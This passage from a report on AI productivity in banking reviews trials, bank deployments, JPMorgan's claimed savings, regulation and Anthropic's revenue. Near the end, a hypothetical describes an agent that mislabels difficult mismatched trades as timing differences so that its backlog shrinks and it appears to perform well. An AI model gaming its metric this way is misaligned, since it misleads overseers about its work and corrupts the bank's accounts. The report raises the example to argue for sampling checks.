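Even the hedge funds' advantage may not last. Chen, Sialm and Xu, in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied funds that have used various kinds of AI since the early 2010s. These funds beat other hedge funds at first, but their lead shrank over time, even among the earliest adopters. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, so the same may not happen with language models. Still, one would expect a lead to shrink if rivals adopt the same methods.

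### Loan officers and bank advisers

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined what people add to an AI system's decisions. A Chinese company that lends to small businesses let an AI model make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. When a cap on interest rates made the model reject too many applicants, the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. An officer receives the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant for about 30 minutes and then sets the amount, interest rate and term.

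On average, the officers' decisions in 2024 earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases. Loans that the officers approved against the AI's recommendation made up 61% of the sample.

The officers added more when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when they were tired, knew the borrower personally or had to assess an unfamiliar industry. But the study includes only approved loans, so it doesn't count the defaults officers avoided by turning down borrowers the AI had approved.

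The model mainly predicts credit risk from about 20,000 variables, so it differs greatly from an agent that helps someone write a report. The study still suggests that human review helps when the reviewer has information the model lacks and enough time to think. This is relevant to wealth management because advisers also learn things in conversation that aren't in any file.

*A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes a better test of bank advisers, an ongoing trial with more than 700 relationship managers in about 300 BBVA branches in Spain and Mexico. Half of the branches get a three-hour course on using AI in daily work. The trial runs until June 2027 and will compare client meetings, sales, customer satisfaction and the scores that determine managers' bonuses. Managers in both groups already have AI, so the trial can measure only the effect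 of the training, not the effect of AI itself.

Two other trials are registered. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* will test AI advice for loan officers, and *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South* will test a decision tool at a large financial organisation in Uganda.

### Agents at work

The most detailed trial of an agent comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. In the treatment group, an agent answered customers with standard problems while a worker supervised, and the worker handled all other chats. In the control group, workers handled all chats.

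Chats became 3.2% shorter overall, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. Chats suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The table compares agent-started chats with similar chats in the control group.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating |
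|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |

When the agent failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start, but the chats it finished alone saved enough time to make up for this. Customers gave those chats low ratings even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem, so they may have disliked the agent's manner, which might bother a wealth manager's clients even more.

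Chats that didn't involve the agent also became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, because workers switched between customers less often. Standard problems made up 5.8% of all chats, so a 16.8% saving on them contributes about one percentage point to the overall gain. Most of the gain therefore came from workers having more attention for other customers. If an agent took over a junior banker's formatting, the banker might similarly do better work on the valuation.

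*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each, with better text but worse images. Better text led more people to click on the ads, so part of the gain had commercial value.

In February 2026 Bojinov registered a trial, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, that comes closer to a bank's choice between AI products. About 2,000 employees of a large company were to do tasks with Microsoft's standard Copilot assistant, an agent built centrally, or agents built with local knowledge of the work. The main measure is the quality of their work. The registration contains no results.

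### Consultants, data analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomized trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, and another $15 if experts graded it at least 5 out of 7.

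AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24. If every task had sped up equally, each would have taken about 45% less time. Grades also rose by 0.6 points, or 0.34 standard deviations.

The gains came mostly from analysis and writing. On tasks that involved several steps with outside tools, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, base pay rose by only $0.18 a minute, which could be due to chance. Participants had only a chatbot, so they had to do those steps themselves. A coding agent could do many of them, so this result is a poor guide to what agents would add.

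### Why novices and experts gain differently

In older trials, the weakest workers gained most. In the best-known study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% for less experienced workers, but did almost nothing for the most skilled, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). AI Native Landscape's *Generative AI at Work* reports that the study used data from 2020 to 2022, when language models were far weaker. In another early trial, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that those who had performed below average improved by 43% and the rest by 17%.

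An assistant that suggests good answers helps people most when they don't already know them. Someone using an agent also has to assign the work clearly and notice when it goes wrong, which favours experts. *Who the Agent Rewards* cites Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people who showed more expertise got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. Because people chose their own tasks, this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

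The accountants fit this pattern too. Murray reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software was unsure of its answer, while juniors more often accepted the answer and gained less. More experienced accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which require more judgement.

Both patterns can arise under the earlier formula for the chance of a correct result, a + (1 − a) × c × w. For example, a junior might get half of a set of entries right working alone and catch 20% of the AI's errors, while a senior might get 90% right working alone and catch 80% of the errors.

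| Correct entries | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 90% |
| With an AI that is right 70% of the time | 73% | 92% |
| With an AI that is right 40% of the time | 46% | 83% |

With the better AI, the junior gains 23 points and the senior only two. But the junior still leaves 27 errors in every 100 entries, which a more senior colleague has to find. With the worse AI, both would do better working by hand, and the senior is more likely to realise this. In a bank, an agent could therefore make a first-year analyst look much more productive while adding to the vice-president's workload.

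But the kind of tool doesn't explain every result. *AI and jobs* also describes a trial in which a chatbot supported 40 salespeople, and the skilled ones gained most.

### Why measured and reported savings differ

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People readily notice how fast an agent works but can easily forget the minutes they spend rewording requests or looking for errors.

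Survey questions can also be too narrow. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey of engineers about how much time their own AI tool had saved or lost them. The answers leave out the time engineers spent on material colleagues had made with AI. They also leave out mental effort, which 31% of technical users said agents had increased and 51% said they had reduced. When users described how they lost time, 18% of the answers mentioned checking, which sometimes took more time than the AI had saved.

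Suppose an agent drafts a pitch in minutes that would have taken an analyst three hours. The analyst spends an hour briefing the agent and correcting the draft, and the vice-president spends 45 minutes longer than usual reviewing it. The analyst may remember saving almost three hours. Timing the analyst's work would show a saving of two hours, but the team as a whole has saved an hour and a quarter.

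An agent's running time is an even worse guide to how much staff time it saves. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of agents on audit work, agents typically finished in seven to twelve minutes, while auditors estimated two to twelve hours for the same tasks. Neither figure includes a senior auditor's review or corrections. If a two-hour task still needs an hour of review and half an hour of corrections, the firm saves 25% of its staff time, rather than the 90% suggested by a twelve-minute run.

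Workers can also underestimate the gain. Alibaba's records showed that chats were shorter even when the agent never joined them, an effect that staff might not have credited to the agent.

### The effects side by side

The table lists these results beside those for programmers. The measures differ too much to rank the results exactly. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Workers | Speed or amount of work | Quality | Who did best | Effect on the firm's results |
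|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers at 718 firms | 30% more lines of code | More changes needed revision | – | No detectable rise in finished software |
| Experienced programmers in METR's trials | From 19% slower to 18% less time | – | – | – |
| Accountants | 3.5 fewer hours of data entry a week | More detailed records | Experienced accountants | 55% more clients each, partly for other reasons |
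| Equity analysts | More reports soon after earnings | Richer reports, less accurate forecasts | Those with lighter workloads | Less trading in response |
| Hedge funds | – | – | Large, older funds with AI specialists | Returns 2–4% a year higher |
| Loan officers who had AI advice | – | – | Those with information the AI lacked | Profit 0.5% of the loan lower than with AI alone |
| Alibaba support workers with an agent | Chats 3.2% shorter | Lower ratings on the agent's chats | – | – |
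| Consultants, data analysts and managers | 81% more base pay per minute | 0.34 standard deviations better | – | – |
| Support workers, 2020–2022 | 15% more productive | Slightly worse for some skilled workers | Less experienced workers | – |
| People making ads with an agent | 50% more ads each | Better text, worse images | – | More clicks on ads with better text |

Few of these studies measure how the gain affects what the firm earns. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, measures this at an online retailer that added generative AI to seven customer-facing processes. In randomized experiments with millions of users in 2023 and 2024, sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on how much AI improved on what the company already did. A bank can't measure so directly how building a merger model faster affects its revenue.

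### When a model that fails alone still helps

In both the worker studies and the benchmarks, AI helps most with short pieces of analysis and writing, and less with long jobs that involve many tools. Equity analysts' experience also resembles the trading tests, in which agents with more news didn't earn more.

Agents that score poorly on benchmarks can still be useful. Alibaba's agent needed a person in 65% of its chats and still saved time. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes a study in which agents worked 88% faster than people but succeeded less often and sometimes invented data. When people handed over only the repetitive, easily programmed parts of the work, efficiency rose by 69% and quality stayed at the human level. Bankers could divide work the same way with the agents that never produced a finished piece of work in BankerToolBench. For example, an agent could collect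 filings and build a first table while an analyst chooses the assumptions.

The hedge-fund results seem to contradict the trading tests, where agents showed no skill at picking stocks. The results may differ because ChatGPT helped the funds read hundreds of conference calls, while experienced managers decided which signals to trade on and how much to risk.

In Merali's trial, each additional year of model progress cut the time people took to complete a task by about 8%. Models trained with more computing power also did better work on their own, but the work people produced with their help did not improve. Merali suggests that people stop once the result seems good enough. If bankers do the same, a much better model may let them finish earlier without improving the valuation they send to the client.

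## What banks report from their own use

Large banks often publish how many of their employees use AI but say much less about what they gain from it. At JPMorgan Chase, 150,000 people use the bank's internal AI platform every week and think it saves them about four hours each. The bank leaves those hours out of its financial estimates because it considers them too vague. The most detailed accounts of agents cover operations, where staff record trades and check new clients, rather than analysis or trading.

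The number of users is the weakest kind of evidence that AI is worth its cost. Staff estimates of the hours they save are somewhat stronger. Measured process times, lower costs and higher revenue are stronger still, roughly in that order, though a careful measurement of process time can be stronger evidence than an unexplained cost figure.

### Analysts

InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan unveils AI training push for new hires* reports that Mary Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management arm, told investors in 2024 that AI had already saved some analysts two to four hours of their workday by taking over repetitive tasks. That would be a large saving for those analysts, but "some" could mean a handful. If 50 analysts out of 1,000 save three hours of a ten-hour day, the whole group saves 1.5% of its time.

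Erdoes gave a better-defined example in the business heads' session of JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (February 2026). Her division had 200 people whose controls work involved reading more than 50 pages, comparing the contents and asking the right questions about them. The division built an AI tool for this work with 80 specific prompts. The tool has since spread to 3,000 people across the company, and Erdoes thinks another 3,000 to 5,000 could benefit.

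The tool's spread to other teams suggests that they found it useful, although managers may also adopt AI because their bosses want to see it in use. Erdoes said the tool makes the work safer and less error-prone, but gave no error rates from before and after. A controls review resembles a junior banker's search through a data room, but it can reuse the same 80 prompts, while each deal raises some questions of its own.

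Bank of America uses AI to help investment bankers prepare pitchbooks, the slide decks that banks show to prospective clients. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, quotes the bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, as saying that nearly everything the bank demonstrated a year ago is now "live in a scaled fashion". This tells us about availability, but every banker could have the tool and still spend hours correcting its drafts, as BankerToolBench's results suggest they would.

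Doug Petno, co-head of JPMorgan's investment bank, told investors that he sees real productivity gains for bankers and sales staff, and that the bank can track measures for each main category of AI project. But he also described a large group of projects as "table stakes and non-measurable", meaning that the bank needs them to compete and may never know how much they earned.

### Trading and treasury desks

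Goldman Sachs came close to directly testing whether coding agents help traders. It let traders and bankers use Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for months, then ended their access. According to reports by Bloomberg and Techstrong.ai, summarised in *Goldman Sachs* (Cornelißen, 2026), traders used the tools to monitor the flow of clients' trades, produce text and charts, and build models of their positions. In July 2026, Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, was still praising staff outside the technology division for building software that they then handed to developers.

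In October, the bank updated its internal policy to limit use to engineers and quantitative specialists. According to Cornelißen, the affected teams had no internal replacement, their work slowed down again and some staff were angry. PYMNTS reports that the bank cited productivity and risk management as reasons.

The slowdown suggests that the tools had saved traders time, though nobody has published a measurement. Goldman evidently decided that the time saved wasn't enough. In an afternoon, a trader can build a useful program that flags unusual client orders. If the format of the data feed changes while she is on holiday, the program may stop working or, worse, miss orders without anyone noticing. Engineers would probably end up having to test, secure and maintain it. Goldman may therefore have hit the same bottleneck as the software companies whose reviewers had too much code to read.

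In *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, Harrison (2026) expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers, and thinks they have good reasons. Other banks have so far chosen differently. PYMNTS reports that BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through Eliza, a centrally controlled platform, and that the Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit. The banks seem to agree that the tools are useful but disagree about who should build software with them.

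*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes a July research note in which JPMorgan's researchers tested eight investment agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent classifies the market as one of four types, such as "stagflation" (weak growth with high inflation), and shifts money between assets accordingly. In simulations on roughly two decades of past data, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds after adjustment for risk. The best one earned 0.7 percentage points more a year than that portfolio, with smaller swings in value.

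These simulations have the same weakness as other tests on old prices, because the models may remember events such as the 2008 crash. The best of eight agents is also likely to have had some luck. If its yearly return typically differed from the standard portfolio's by about three points in either direction, a 0.7-point lead over 20 years would give a t-statistic of about 1, half the usual threshold. The agent's smaller swings are evidence in its favour, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model remembered past events.

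Using models to make small improvements in trading may be worth more to a bank than other uses. Troy Rohrbaugh, the investment bank's other co-head, told investors that a gain of a quarter of a basis point in foreign exchange would matter at JPMorgan's scale. On $1 trillion of trades, that would be $25 million. He gave this as an example of the advantage of size, not as a measured result, but it is consistent with the simulated tests in which models saved about one basis point when they split up large orders.

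There is less evidence on treasury work, which means managing cash and short-term funding. Almazora reports that JPMorgan considers corporate treasury well suited to agents, and Petno mentioned better cash-flow forecasts for clients. Neither statement includes a measured effect.

### Wealth managers

Banks have publicly reported giving more agents to wealth managers than to traders, mostly for preparation and reminders. Morgan Stanley launched its first generative AI tool in September 2023. By July 2026, according to Almazora, its agents helped advisers with routine tasks, and the bank planned to test assistants that would talk to clients at any hour. It was also preparing agents that would send advisers reminders and recommendations about their clients. Koren Maranca, who heads AI for the bank's wealth business, said people would always oversee the agents and the agents wouldn't make portfolio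 decisions on their own.

Kell reports that Morgan Stanley hopes the time saved will let each adviser serve more clients, as optimists predict for wealth management. The bank could test this by giving the agents to randomly chosen branches first, much as BBVA is doing with AI training. It would then need to compare branches on the number of clients, the money they bring and how many of them leave. If advisers only finished work earlier, the bank would see a productivity gain but no new business.

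UBS lets agents do more. Its agents collect information from meetings, accounts and emails, and generate thousands of alerts a day for advisers. An alert might warn that a client's annuity, a contract that pays a regular income, is about to mature, so the client will need to reinvest the money. Once the adviser approves a transaction, the agents can carry out the trade or transfer.

The number of alerts could measure either help or extra work. If each alert takes two minutes to read, 5,000 alerts a day take about 167 hours. If one in ten leads to a useful call, advisers spend 20 minutes reading for each useful call, which may be a good use of their time. If only one in a hundred does, they spend more than three hours. The equity analysts who used FactSet's tool had a similar problem when extra information made their forecasts worse.

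Citi has gone further towards replacing part of the adviser's role. In April 2026 it introduced Citi Sky, which Kell describes as an AI wealth adviser, built with Google's technology. Results from a system like this would be direct evidence of whether clients accept advice from software, particularly if Citi reports how many keep using it after the market falls.

### Operations and customer service

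Goldman's best-known agents work on trade accounting and client onboarding. Trade accounting involves matching the bank's records with the other party's and with bank statements. Onboarding includes the legal checks on who a new client is and who owns the client's companies. Argenti told American Banker in early 2026 that the agents read documents, pick out the people and companies named in them, and decide whether the bank needs to ask for more information. If a client and her spouse each own part of a company, for example, the agent should recognise that the spouse needs a separate check.

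Argenti said that people and agents together could handle "five to ten times the cases" with the same staff. That requires the average human time per case to fall by 80% to 90%. Suppose a check now takes a person an hour, and that with agents every case still needs three minutes of human approval and 15% of cases need another 40 minutes of investigation. The average falls to nine minutes, and the team can handle 6.7 times as many cases. If 40% need investigation, the average is 19 minutes and the team can handle only 3.2 times as many.

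The goal is therefore plausible if most cases are simple, but it is still a forecast. In July, Almazora described the work the partnership was meant to automate but gave no results. The October restrictions applied to coding tools used by traders and bankers, so they aren't evidence that the accounting and onboarding agents failed.

Optimists argue, with good reason, for starting with operations, because banks have already written down many of the rules. A new employee can learn from a manual which identity documents the bank accepts, but not how to win over a nervous chief executive. Geeraerts (2026) suggests in *Banks should not count humans out in adoption of agentic AI* that banks may first find a balance between people and agents in post-trade processing.

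Ordinary software follows written rules more reliably than agents, which often broke them in the planning-system tests. Agents are most useful where the rule is clear but the evidence is messy. For example, a program can easily apply a rule that the bank must check every owner above a certain share, but it can't so easily find those owners in a scanned company register in another language. An agent can extract the names and percentages for the program to check against the rule. A person can check the result quickly if each name links to its source page, and Anthropic says Claude provides such links.

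Automatic checks matter because there are so many exceptions. Suppose a bank has two million exceptions a day. An agent that settles 95% of them and gets only one in 200 of those wrong still makes 9,500 mistakes a day. If a comparison with the ledger catches 99% of the mistakes, 95 remain. Few people could catch thousands of mistakes a day by reading, so the agent depends on ordinary software to check its work.

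Criminals also try to get through onboarding with forged documents, and an agent might miss something that would make a person suspicious. Argenti replies that people are very easy to fool, especially at the end of a shift. He expects the best defence to combine human judgement with AI that notices small details. That's reasonable, but a bank can test it by giving the same forgeries to people, agents and mixed teams.

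BNY treats some of its agents as "digital employees". Almazora reports that each has a login, specific tasks and a nickname, such as Payment Pete. A human manager trains each agent and checks its work in something like a performance review. The job titles are partly marketing, but naming a manager is useful because that person knows they are responsible for the agent's mistakes.

The clearest measured gain comes from Bank of America's customer service. In summer 2026, the bank gave more than 18,000 service representatives EricaAssist, which suggests guidance during calls. The bank reports that the average call became nearly a minute shorter. If each representative takes 50 calls a day, saving one minute per call would save 15,000 hours a day, equal to the work of almost 1,900 people on eight-hour shifts.

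Call systems record times automatically, so this is better evidence than a staff survey. But part of the change could come from easier questions or other improvements, and shorter calls aren't necessarily better. In Alibaba's trial, the chats that its agent started were shorter but got lower ratings. Bank of America would strengthen its claim by also reporting repeat calls and customer satisfaction for representatives with and without the tool.

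JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026) gives a broader measure. Chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum says that accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank rose 6% in a year. The figure uses actual staff numbers, so it can't be the result of employees misjudging their own time. But Barnum gives it as an example of efficiency in general and doesn't say how much of the rise came from AI.

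### The $2 billion at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, made the best-known claim about money in a television interview in October 2025. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Says AI Cost Savings Now Match Money Spent* (2025) reports that the bank spends $2 billion a year on developing AI and saves about the same amount. The number has a longer history:

| Date | What the bank or its executives said |
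|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI is worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion |
| September 2024 | Its value is closer to $2 billion, much of it from preventing fraud |
| October 2025 | About $2 billion of yearly benefit for $2 billion of yearly spending |
| February 2026 | $600 million of efficiencies identified in technology, some of them related to AI |
| April 2026 | No savings figure in the AI section of Dimon's letter to shareholders |

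Daniel Pinto, then the bank's president, gave the 2024 figures and told investors that "a lot of that is related to prevention of fraud", Banking Dive reports. Banks have long used machine learning to spot suspicious payments, and that software has little in common with an agent that builds a valuation. The figures therefore aren't estimates of what language models save, either overall or for analysts.

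Dimon described the $2 billion less precisely than the headline did. Entrepreneur's *JPMorgan Chase Is Saving $2 Billion a Year Using AI* quotes him as saying that the bank can show some of the benefit in detail, such as fewer staff or less time spent. For the rest, he said, "It just improved service." Better service has value, but the bank had to estimate how much. If benefit and spending were both about $2 billion, the net gain that year was close to zero, although some of the spending may pay off later.

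The bank's more recent documents are cautious. Barnum said in February that no single efficiency project was likely to be material for a company of JPMorgan's size. The $600 million of efficiencies he mentioned equals about 3% of the bank's $19.8 billion technology budget for 2026, and only part of it comes from AI. But the bank's April letter predicts a huge effect on productivity in the long run. In the bank's *Future-Ready by Design*, chief operating officer Jennifer Piepszak says that AI delivers "measurable value" in credit, fraud and personalisation, but she does not publish the measurements.

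Dimon explained what the bank leaves out in his own session of JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026). The bank calculates a financial value for many AI projects, but not for the general assistant that 150,000 people use each week. "They think they're saving four hours," he said, and the bank doesn't see those hours as reduced headcount. (He said four hours a day. The official transcript corrects this to four hours a week, so anyone who quotes the spoken version overstates the claim fivefold.)

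The total would be much larger if it included those hours. Four hours a week for 150,000 people is 600,000 hours, the work of 15,000 full-time employees, or nearly 5% of JPMorgan's staff. At an illustrative cost of $70 an hour over 48 weeks, those hours would be worth about $2 billion a year. A bank that counted them could therefore report twice the benefit of a bank that used the same tools but didn't. Staff may have overestimated the savings, as programmers did in METR's first trial. They may also have used the time to do more work, do better work or go home earlier.

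### Which claims are common

The published claims become rarer as the evidence gets stronger.

| Kind of evidence | Example | How common | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users counted | 90% of Bank of America's staff use its internal assistant, and 87% of Citi's have adopted Stylus, a document tool | Very common | May include people who hardly use it |
| Hours staff say they save | Four hours a week at JPMorgan | Fairly common | People misjudge their own time |
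| Process times measured | Calls nearly a minute shorter at Bank of America | Rare | Other changes may explain part of it |
| Costs cut | About $2 billion of benefit at JPMorgan | Rare | Includes older AI and improved service |
| Revenue raised | A hypothetical gain in currency trading at JPMorgan | Very rare | Markets and competitors also affect revenue |

Banks can easily say what they expect to earn from a specific technology project. Dimon said that $30 million spent on payments technology could bring in $60 million or $70 million of extra revenue indefinitely. He was talking about payments systems in general, where the bank can count the business that new features bring in, whereas an analyst's AI assistant has no such direct link to revenue.

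Adoption surveys have similar limits. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) reports a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting agents. A bank where ten people are trying an agent counts the same in that figure as one with hundreds of agents in daily use. KPMG also advises banks on dividing work between agents and employees, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

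*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, Risk.net, 2026) argues that readers should take claims about adoption "with a pinch of salt", because banks have no clear definition of an agent or way to gauge the return. Kell calls EricaAssist an agent, although it guides a person who is talking to a customer. UBS's agents can move a client's money once an adviser approves. A survey that counts both as "agents" can't show how much work banks are willing to delegate.

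### What holds deployment back

A bank remains responsible for work it gives to an agent. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, the Forrester analyst, told American Banker that regulators are increasingly clear about this, and that banks should treat language models as rigorously as any other quantitative model. That means testing the model before use, writing down its limits and monitoring it afterwards. Language models are awkward to test because the same request can produce different answers and the supplier can change the model. Bandyopadhyay therefore advises banks to design systems that let them switch suppliers.

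Older rules on advice and supervision apply too. In the US, brokers must supervise their staff and keep records of their business communications, and Regulation Best Interest requires them to act in a retail client's best interest when they recommend an investment. The EU's MiFID II requires firms to assess whether advice suits the client, and the UK has kept a similar requirement. The UK also makes named senior managers accountable for their parts of a bank. The EU's newer AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, which affects lending more than valuations or pitches.

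These duties still apply when software writes the first draft. If an agent drafts an email that recommends replacing a client's annuity, the firm must keep the email and be able to show why the recommendation suited that client. An adviser who approves 40 such drafts in an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to check the client's circumstances. Such rules can limit productivity gains even when the agent writes well. But they can also help agents, because the software can check a draft against a clear list of required facts before sending it.

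Almazora reports that regulators and bank executives are scrutinising how quickly banks give agents access to internal systems, because the frameworks for overseeing agents are still being developed. Bank of America's Gopalkrishnan has been cautious about autonomous agents and feels that recent incidents of agents going rogue have proved him right.

Banks are also divided over whether to let outside agents into their systems. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan said in October 2026 it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, citing security risks. Morgan Stanley is opening its systems for managing employees' company shares to agents built by its corporate clients, and plans to offer this to all 3,400 of them by next year. The cases differ, because an employer's agent that retrieves share-plan data through an approved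 connection is easier to control than an agent that has a customer's password.

Singh (2026), in *Bankers are asking the wrong questions about artificial intelligence*, argues that the main barrier is the state of banks' underlying systems, not the ability of the models. If a client has three different addresses in three databases, an agent may read all of them correctly and still send a letter to the wrong one. JPMorgan seems to agree at least in part, since Barnum said the bank has to keep modernising its code and data to benefit from AI.

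### How a bank decides what an agent may do

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says that besides judging an agent's capabilities, a bank has to set the limits of delegation, consider the consequences of errors and decide who can intervene. Banks already set such limits at different points. UBS lets its agents carry out a transaction only after an adviser approves it. At Goldman, according to Bandyopadhyay, Claude handles part of the workflow, while the accounting and compliance systems keep the official records.

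A simple formula shows why the consequences matter as much as the error rate. The expected daily loss from an agent's mistakes is:

Loss = N × e × (1 − c) × D

Here N is the number of actions a day, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of mistakes caught in time, and D is the average damage from a mistake that gets through. If an agent sends advisers 2,000 alerts a day, 2% are wrong, 80% of those mistakes are caught, and each of the others does $50 of damage, the average loss is $400 a day. If an agent makes 200 trades a day, only 0.5% are wrong, the same share of mistakes is caught, and each of the others does $20,000 of damage, the average loss is $4,000 a day. The trading agent loses ten times as much even though it acts a tenth as often and has a quarter of the error rate.

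A bank needs the error rate to use the formula, but executives rarely mention one when they describe the gains. Argenti gave none for Goldman's agents. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, told American Banker only that no AI system can guarantee zero errors and that Anthropic trains Claude to admit when it is uncertain.

The formula also treats each mistake as separate, which may be too optimistic. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can take an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal, and that the problems can compound as it keeps working in the bank's systems. For example, an agent told to clear mismatched trades might label the difficult ones as timing differences that will resolve themselves. The list of mismatches would get shorter and the agent would appear to be doing well, but the next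 day's accounts would start from the wrong balances. A bank could catch this by having someone investigate a random sample of the cleared trades each day.

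## Revenue, profit and jobs

Anthropic's revenue from businesses has grown greatly in 2026, and its heaviest coding users each bring in far more revenue than its office users. Most companies that buy AI still report no effect on their profits. Banks are hiring fewer juniors and cutting support staff, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much of this is due to AI.

### Four sums of money

Someone who asks whether AI makes money could be asking what AI companies earn, what their customers spend, what the customers save, or what the customers earn in addition. Customers usually spend more than AI companies earn, because they also have to pay people to connect the agents to their systems and supervise them. For a customer:

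Change in profit = costs saved + extra revenue − total spending on AI

Suppose two rival banks share $1 billion a year in merger fees and both buy agents to write pitches. Together they send twice as many pitches, but companies agree to no more mergers than before.

| Both banks together | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the AI company | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total spending on AI | $30 million | $50 million |
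| Costs saved | $10 million | $20 million |
| Extra revenue | $0 | $0 |
| Change in profit | −$20 million | −$30 million |

The AI company's revenue doubles while the banks lose money. Neither bank would necessarily stop, for fear of falling behind the other.

An AI company's revenue can also understate what customers gain. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators its newest Opus model reduced customers' cost per task by about 40%. A bank that used to pay $100,000 for a set of tasks would then pay $60,000, and the $40,000 it saved would be lost revenue for Anthropic. To keep its revenue level, Anthropic would need customers to give it two-thirds more tasks. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, cites the company's estimate that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second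 and third quarters of 2026.

### What AI companies earn from coding

The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 for its initial public offering, replacing drafts that had leaked in September. It shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing reported another $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter.

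Over those nine months, 79% of revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. The 79% includes revenue from coding and from other software built on Claude, such as a shop's customer-service bot or a bank's document reader.

Anthropic's prospectus compares spending by Claude Code users with spending by other users. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users") gives the third-quarter figures for companies on the Enterprise plan. Users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

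That compares the heaviest coders with average office workers, so it exaggerates the difference between typical users. But at those rates, in a company where 500 people use Claude Code and 500 don't, the 25 heaviest coders would cost as much as all 500 non-users.

Anthropic last announced a revenue figure for Claude Code in February 2026, when it said the product's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* puts the whole company's run rate at $14 billion at the time, so Claude Code's share was about 18%. Coding's full share must have been higher, because other companies also run their coding tools on Claude and pay for it by usage. The 18% figure is also old, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and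 the third.

Figures for other companies are mostly estimates. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that early in 2026 OpenAI's Codex was earning $1 billion a year and Cursor, a coding tool, $2 billion. Nearly all of Cursor's revenue comes from coding. Coding's share of OpenAI's business revenue can't be calculated from the estimate, which doesn't include that total. MindStudio, a software vendor, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that coding makes up 51% of companies' use of generative AI. That estimate measures use rather than revenue, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

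| Figure | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue: $17 billion in one quarter | July–September 2026 | Disclosed in the prospectus |
| Enterprise users without Claude Code: under $75 a month each | July–September 2026 | Disclosed in the prospectus |
| Claude Code: over $2.5 billion a year | February 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic's run rate: $80 billion a year | October 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
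| Cursor: $2 billion a year | Early 2026 | Sacra's estimate |
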